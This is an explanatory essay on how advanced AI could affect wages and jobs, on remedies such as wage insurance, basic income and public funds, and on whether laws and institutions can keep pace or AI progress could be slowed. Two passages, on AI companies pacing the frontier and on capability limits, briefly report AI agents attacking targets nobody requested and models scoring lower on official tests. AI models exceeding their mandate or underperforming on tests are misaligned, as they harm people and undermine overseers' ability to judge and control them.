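The wage collapse need not be permanent. Technology stays fixed in the main scenario, but if AI research made the whole economy 2.8 times as productive, wages would return to their starting level. In another scenario, a burst of automation is followed by slower progress on the hardest tasks, and wages start to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up. Societies could also reserve some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people. Scarce land and minerals would make the collapse worse by slowing the accumulation of capital.

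Korinek and Suh treat the whole country as one household that owns all the machines. That household gets much richer as wages collapse, because its income from capital soars. Real households own very different amounts of capital, so many would lose most of their income unless they received some of the returns on capital.

### Office workers and electricians in 2030

The Anthropic model covers less complete automation, in which AI does mental work but there are no advanced robots. In its extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. People in "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI, and 17.9 percent of them are unemployed.

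Wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher than they would have been without AI. In this model, AI doesn't do the work of electricians or builders, so that work limits output and employers pay more for it. Total labour income is almost the same as without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Owners of capital therefore receive nearly all the extra output.

The paper also tests what happens when capital is easier or harder to expand. The table compares GDP and wages in the extreme scenario in 2030 with those in an economy without AI.

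| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% higher | 9% lower | 41% |
| 3% (main version) | 32% higher | 10% higher | 45% |
| 6% | 37% higher | 18% higher | 47% |
| Unlimited | 43% higher | 30% higher | 49% |

When capital is slow to expand, the average worker earns less even though the economy is a fifth larger. A shortage of chips or power plants could therefore hurt workers, unless it also slowed the spread of AI enough to protect their jobs.

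Another test varies how readily employers cut pay. If pay adjusts freely, cognitive workers' wages end up 42 percent lower than they would have been without AI, but only 2.6 percent of these workers are unemployed. If pay adjusts very slowly, their wages are 3 percent higher than they would have been without AI, but 24 percent of them are unemployed.

The model probably understates the losses of people who change occupation. In the model, a manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns the same as other electricians, but learning the trade takes years. The gains for manual workers may not last. If robots could do their jobs, as Binder expects, these workers would face the same competition as office workers.

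Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up cognitive workers' losses in full would cost about 9 percent of GDP. The United States spends about that much on its two big programmes for older people, Social Security (pensions) and Medicare (health care), put together. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off. But compensation could be harder to afford if AI replaced many workers while saving less on each task, and capital were slow to expand. In that scenario, GDP is only 7 percent higher, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

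Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect milder effects. They predicted that if AI progress was rapid, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth.

### What has happened to jobs so far

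The clearest sign of AI in the labour market is that some young people are finding it harder to get hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for millions of American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, and rose by about 10 percent in less exposed occupations. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

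Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not to help with tasks they still do themselves. Young workers may be more affected because AI is good at applying knowledge learned from books, which is most of what a new graduate offers.

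This is good evidence that something has changed for young workers, but weaker evidence that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT was released. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so high rates are unlikely to fully explain it.

Denmark has better data on who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 2 percent. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

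These findings are evidence against the idea that early chatbots displaced young Danes, but the data end in December 2024, before AI could complete long tasks on its own. Comparing workplaces may also miss some effects, because about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots even where employers did not promote them. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes contrasting evidence from the United States, where Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that companies adopting AI reduced junior employment relative to senior employment, mainly by slowing hiring.

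Newer American studies also disagree. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find new jobs. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026. Both could be right if some graduates who would once have become programmers are taking other jobs, possibly for less money. *Class of 2026*, from the think tank EPI, finds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI.

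Studies that find no effect of AI on employment offer only limited reassurance. Workers say AI saves them only about 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, so even a large effect per hour saved would be hard to detect. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, reran two comparisons that had found no clear decline in employment. Under their main assumptions, neither could rule out that employers had used all the saved time to cut jobs. AI has not caused mass unemployment, but the data can't yet show whether much heavier use would.

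### Retraining and wage insurance

Retraining helps most if the economy still needs people in other occupations. The United States tried it on a large scale with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered training and longer unemployment benefits to people who had lost jobs to foreign competition. Benjamin Hyman (2018) compared applicants who happened to be assigned lenient officials with applicants assigned strict ones. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, though by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year.

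Some newer programmes do better by training people for particular jobs that local employers need to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that they raised earnings by roughly a tenth to a third. But these programmes chose their trainees carefully, so they might work less well if they were open to everyone who loses a job. If AI progresses rapidly, a job could also disappear before trainees finish a two-year course for it.

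Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they take a new job at lower pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered this to workers aged 50 and over, which let Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compare people just above and below the age limit. Karger and colleagues report that the insurance shortened unemployment by almost four months, raised total earnings by more than $18,000, and paid for itself.

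Wage insurance is one of the best-supported options for a moderate shock. It could help a laid-off manager accept a junior job instead of waiting for another management position. But it can't help someone who has no job to move to, and it would be very expensive if wages collapsed across the economy.

### Basic income, guaranteed jobs and shared capital

A basic income goes to everyone, whether or not they work. In a trial that Sam Altman helped to fund, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. Their stress fell and their mental health improved at first, but both effects faded after the first year. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. These recipients worked slightly more than other unemployed people and were more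 satisfied with their lives, although a change in benefit rules complicates the comparison.

These trials are good evidence against the fear that most people would stop working, but they can't show what would happen to wages, prices or taxes if everyone received the money. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of today's GDP. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI adds about $11 trillion to GDP in 2030, so the country could afford the payments if the government managed to tax enough of the gain.

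Under a job guarantee, the government offers work to anyone who can't find it. In 2020, the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl began offering a job to everyone who had been unemployed for at least a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner (2022) found that participants had higher incomes, more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose, and that long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply. But only about a hundred people took part, and finding useful work for millions would be much harder, especially if machines could do most of it better.

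Shared ownership would give people a direct claim on the returns to capital. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and usually pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that these payments had no effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs, though more people worked part-time.

A fund for AI would have to be far larger. In the extreme scenario, a fund that owned a tenth of American capital could pay each adult roughly $5,500 a year after replacing worn-out equipment. Buying that share would cost at least $7 trillion at today's values. Buying later could cost more, because share prices would rise once investors expected the boom. Shared ownership is still the remedy that best fits Korinek and Suh's scenario, because its payments would grow with the economy even after wages had collapsed.

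### What economists and the public support

In a survey by Karger and colleagues, about 72 percent of the economists surveyed supported retraining for an economy with AI, but only 37 percent supported a universal basic income and 14 percent a job guarantee. The general public supported all three.

The economists' preferences make sense if AI displaces people gradually and leaves plenty of other work, as most of them expect. They make less sense if machines learn to do nearly everything, because there would be few jobs to retrain for. The public's broader support could reflect greater fear of losing work, or less concern about the cost.

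Taxes on AI's profits might also do little for people outside the countries that collect them. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021) argue that AI could concentrate profits in the richest economies and make it harder for poor countries to grow by exporting goods made with cheap labour. A basic income in the United States would not help a garment worker in Bangladesh whose factory closed.

### Status and purpose

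Money replaces only part of what people lose when they lose a job. Gramatneusiedl's experiment included Marienthal, where Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied unemployment in the early 1930s. They found that after the textile factory closed, people had far more free time but did less with it. Residents borrowed about half as many library books, even though the library had stopped charging. Jahoda later argued that a job also gives people contact with others and a shared purpose.

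Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated work from income in an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Some received paid work, some a similar amount of money without working, and others neither. Work improved mental wellbeing much more than money alone, and 66 percent of those with jobs were willing to continue for a while without pay. But refugees in a camp have few other ways to fill their days, so people with hobbies, friends and freedom to travel might miss work less.

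German pensioners became more satisfied when they stopped counting as unemployed, which suggests that some of the harm of unemployment comes from social expectations. Those expectations probably wouldn't change within a few years. Korinek and Megan Juelfs (2022) argue that a society trying to maximise welfare would phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and get little from their jobs besides pay. Employers have no reason to follow that order, because they save the most by automating expensive work, whether or not the people doing it love their jobs.

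## Can laws and institutions keep up, or could the pace be slowed?

Wage insurance, a basic income and a public investment fund would all need new laws, which legislatures can take years to pass. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn described such delays as "cultural lag." In one of his examples, factory machines were injuring many American workers by 1870, but most states didn't pass laws to compensate them until after 1910.

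### Why not regulate early?

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why technology is hard to control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this Collingridge's dilemma.

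CFCs are a good example. Chemists developed these gases in 1928 as a safer alternative to the toxic gases then used in refrigerators. Nobody warned that they could damage the ozone layer until 1974, and by then refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans all over the world depended on them.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choices that are easy to reverse, which means watching for mistakes, keeping alternatives available and avoiding commitments that would turn out very badly if a guess were wrong.

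Faster growth would leave less time to discover a technology's harms before it became hard to change. CFCs spread for 46 years before scientists warned that they could damage the ozone layer. At ten times the pace, a product could spread as widely in under five years, but learning how it affects the atmosphere or children's development might still take decades. Equipment, however, would be easier to replace. In an economy that doubled every year, three quarters of all machines would be less than two years old, so a bad design needn't last long. Ownership of the AI systems, and the political power that came with it, could be much harder to change.

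### When technology speeds up and politics doesn't

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call the general problem "asymmetric acceleration." Technology speeds up, but people still need time to deliberate, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. If a century of technological change happened in a decade, each four-year presidential term would contain forty years' worth. Courts would fall even further behind. Oracle sued Google in 2010 for copying parts of its Java software, and the Supreme Court decided the case in 2021. At the faster pace, those 11 years would contain more than a century of change.

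Governments can pass laws quickly in an emergency, but modernizing the systems needed to carry them out can take longer. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package, and the president signed it two weeks after declaring a national emergency over the coronavirus. But legislators who wanted to replace each unemployed worker's full wage had to settle for a flat $600 a week, because many states' computer systems were too old to calculate individual amounts. Most recipients received more than they had earned at work.

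This is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument for preparing early. They accept that advanced AI will help with many problems, so people can leave some of the work until later. But some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to help, and some solutions will work only if people start before then. For example, rivals might agree to share power while nobody knows who will win, but the eventual winner would have little reason to. Their suggestions include spreading data centres across several democracies, removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using AI, and starting work on areas of law that hardly exist yet, such as property in space.

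Collingridge's objection to preparing early is that people must do it before they know what they are preparing for. That is a good reason to begin with measures that would be useful in almost any future. For example, a benefits system that can pay people the right amount within a week is worth having even if AI never causes mass unemployment.

ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement in July from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, over "a vastly shorter time frame." They called for incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI towards complementing people. The statement has only four sentences and proposes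 no particular policy, which probably made it easier to sign. It is good evidence that prominent economists take the possibility of very fast change seriously, but not that they agree on what to do.

### How three institutions have responded

Researchers in theoretical computer science publish much of their best work at conferences, and STOC is one of the most prestigious. It received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before the 2027 conference. For 2027, the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600, and possibly many more under the old rules. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes how AI now lets people produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. The organisers worried that they would have too many papers to discuss properly, and that some speakers wouldn't be able to answer basic questions about their own results.

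They therefore changed the rules before the deadline. Each author can submit at most five papers, including joint ones. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and an author of each paper must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Authors and reviewers can both use AI if they disclose it. STOC listed 1,665 submissions in early November, more than the organisers had expected. The number may have fallen since, because papers without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn.

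If each paper gets three reviews, the 99 committee members will each have to write or delegate about 50 reviews, compared with 24 at the old submission volume. Public submissions help, because reviewers can give a paper to an AI model without breaking confidentiality.

The rules may also exclude good work. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow warns that the limit of five could hurt students whose supervisors write many papers, and that the videos could disadvantage people who aren't native English speakers. His second worry looks justified, because although the organisers first said they would judge the paper and not the video, STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because of a poor talk.

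Still, STOC adapted within one annual cycle. Its committee could decide by vote, and the organisers describe the rules as experiments, so they can drop any that fail. A similar conference, FOCS, is moving more slowly. *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, asks researchers to respond by 4 January 2027 with their views on possible changes, and the results won't be binding.

The European Union has found it much harder to keep up. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to start two years later. But the technical standards for complying with those duties weren't ready. An amendment postponed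 the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

There is a reasonable case for waiting, because without standards companies would have to guess how to meet their duties. But the first group of duties will now start more than six and a half years after the proposal. If the trend in METR's tests continues, the length of task that models can complete will grow between fivefold and sixteenfold during the 16-month postponement.

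The EU can move faster when a harm is obvious and narrow. The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people. Legislators didn't need a technical standard to know what they wanted to stop, and the ban took effect about four months after the amendment did (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026).

Utah is trying a different approach, in which oversight of a medical AI loosens in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a state-approved trial in which its AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list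 of creams and other skin treatments.

This follows Collingridge's advice, since the state can learn from mistakes while they are small and easy to correct. But a small group of patients can fail to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in a thousand, there would be a 61 percent chance that none of the first 500 patients was affected. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but riskier drugs would need many more patients at each stage. AI also changes quickly. If the company replaces the model every few months, results from the first 500 patients may be a poor guide to the version treating the next 5,000.

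### Ways to adapt faster

Staged permission works best when a product's harms appear quickly and affect only the people who use it. It is less suited to technology whose effects depend on how many people have it. A trial with 500 users can't show what happens to wages once every company in an industry has the same AI.

Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a law after seeing how it works. Utah's first AI law, passed in 2024, was due to expire in May 2025. Legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed its requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI. But renewal can become routine. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress set 16 new surveillance powers to expire in December 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date also does little good if companies that dislike a law can wait for it to run out.

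Standing expert bodies can decide new cases without waiting for a new law each time. Britain's first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, but the country did not set up an authority to license fertility treatment and embryo research until 1991. When a London research team asked to edit genes in human embryos in 2015, the authority approved the request in under six months. Parliament had already settled the larger ethical questions, such as how long an embryo can be kept in a laboratory. An AI regulator would need a similar mandate, and enough skilled staff to avoid depending on the companies it oversees for information.

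Governments could also use AI to help officials read evidence, draft rules and check whether companies comply. But suppose a new regulation takes nine months of staff work and 15 months of hearings, public comment and negotiation. AI that did all the staff work instantly would only cut the total from 24 months to 15. People limit how fast the remaining steps can go, often by design, because hearings are meant to give them a say.

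AI could also overwhelm those steps, as it has done to STOC. In 2017 an American regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to drop rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and this was before chatbots could make each comment sound different.

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems exist gets harder as more developers can build them, so societies should also reduce the harm that a given AI ability does once it is widely available. They divide the possible measures into avoiding harmful use, defending against it, and remedying the damage. For scams that use a cloned voice, a government could avoid some harm by making cloning companies check who their customers are. Banks could defend people by delaying unusual transfers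 and remedy the loss by refunding victims, neither of which requires control over AI. British banks have had to refund victims of many transfer scams since October 2024.

Such measures take time to put in place. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first demonstration of an ability and the point when almost anyone can use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that people should use this buffer to prepare, because abilities quickly get cheaper, which usually makes it impossible to stop them from spreading. If prices fall 13-fold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a task that costs $10,000 with today's best model would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two.

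A developer can lengthen the buffer by holding a model back. Scientific American reports that Anthropic at first declined to release its Mythos model publicly because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. The delay gives defenders time to repair their systems, but only until someone else releases an equally capable model. Buffers are more useful for fixing security flaws, which takes engineers weeks, than for helping workers change occupations, which takes years of learning.

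### Proposals to slow AI down

If institutions can't speed up enough, the alternative is to slow the technology. Biologists have done this. In July 1974 a group of prominent scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and researchers complied. Seven months later they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and loosened them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear. But relatively few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public funding, and there was no industry yet.

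In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to pause their most advanced training for six months, and no leading lab did. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Every company and country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone, so the employees wanted governments to be able to order a slowdown later, though they didn't ask for an immediate one.

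In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compared politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Then, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI companies must slow down. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident during a test in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

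Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models are capable enough to study, and he argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also mentions giving the public more time to deliberate, but most of his case is about safety.

In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader controls on the pace of progress. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to develop even better ones. He still rejects a complete pause because he thinks it would be infeasible, would delay great benefits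 and could let authoritarian states get ahead.

Anthropic has chosen on its own to delay some of its work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended, and that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities.

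### How much time would this buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects with its model of AI progress, and Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The estimates for waiting periods assume that the company applies a waiting period to every new model for as long as progress is rapid.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
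|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay achieves so little because staff keep improving their methods with the AI models they already have, so training starts later but with better techniques. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. It may also miss other things Anthropic has done. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley points out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay.

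A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. If the delay kept growing in proportion beyond 60 days, a company would have to wait about six months after each model to gain the one extra year at the bottom of Amodei's range. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

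These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but they are good evidence that the measures announced so far are small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing down from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. On a more generous view, a short wait lets companies and evaluators practise. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a legal waiting period could start at ten days and rise to 90. The developer would register each model version with an auditor, who could allow early use in an emergency, for example to counter another AI already doing damage.

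### Antitrust law and draft bills

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work needn't wait for one.

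The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives aren't enough by themselves. But if the companies did agree, good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its rule against competing on price by arguing that competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought regulators should explain what is allowed.

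A law that set the same limits for everyone would mostly avoid the problem, because companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and put government evaluators inside AI companies. Only one Republican supports it so far. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. That is almost a year after the end of the period in which Amodei fears a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

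A limit on capability growth also requires a way to measure capabilities. Companies might make their models score lower on the official tests, or improve them in areas the tests don't cover. Lifland would prefer to limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research, which is easier to measure. But algorithms keep getting more efficient, so the same amount of computing power would produce more progress each year, and the government would have to keep lowering the limit.

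### What a slowdown would cost

Suppose AI is about to raise growth from 2 to 15 percent a year, and a government postpones the boom by one year. In every later year, people would be about 11 percent poorer than if the boom had started on time. That is a large loss, but it would matter less as people got richer. The delay to medicine would be more serious. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If AI eventually led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, getting the treatments a year later would mean around 6 million more deaths.

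A small reduction in the risk of catastrophe could outweigh even that. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay that lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.07 percentage points would save about as many lives on average. Nobody can measure such a risk that precisely, so people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about whether to slow down. Those who think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe will mostly see the harm in waiting.

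A delay of a few months would help workers and institutions only a little, because the upheaval would start later but be no more gradual. If AI halves an occupation in five years, the layoffs are the same size whether those years begin this winter or next summer. Normal retirement alone could absorb the loss only if the decline took about 27 years. No proposal described here would slow it nearly that much, so displaced workers would need income support even with a slowdown.

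Extra time helps only if people use it. Six more months would let the EU finish a technical standard or a state replace an old benefits computer, but a legislature that hadn't started work could easily do nothing in that time. Governments could also slow particular uses of AI instead of AI research as a whole. Utah's trial limits how fast AI takes over prescribing without delaying its use in finding new drugs. Rules like this slow change where it would do the most harm, and a country can adopt them without falling behind in AI research.

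### Rivals who don't slow down

Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, a company could lose its lead by stopping for half a year, and the whole American industry would risk the same by stopping for a year. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading labs in more than one country to agree. Scientific American notes that an earlier call for a pause came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics see such warnings as business strategy.

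Rivalry is a strong argument against one company or country slowing down for long, but a weaker argument against a short slowdown. Anthropic, for instance, probably loses some of its lead and not much more by delaying six weeks.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about what to do next. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China, so it will probably require an agreement between the two countries. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China kept racing, he would resume research only as fast as needed to avoid losing. Amodei also supports talks with China, but he wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips and doesn't make a slowdown at home depend on a deal. A pause would be a believable signal because it requires a sacrifice,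 but China could also use the time to catch up.

Countries have agreed to limit a profitable technology before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out CFCs in stages, and governments tightened the targets as expert panels reviewed the evidence. The agreement worked partly because chemical companies could develop substitutes, and because a country that cheated gained only a cheaper gas. A country that secretly kept developing AI might gain a decisive military advantage, so each country would need much better evidence that the others were complying. Inspectors could look for the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city. But as algorithms improve, the same work can be done in smaller data centres, which are easier to hide.
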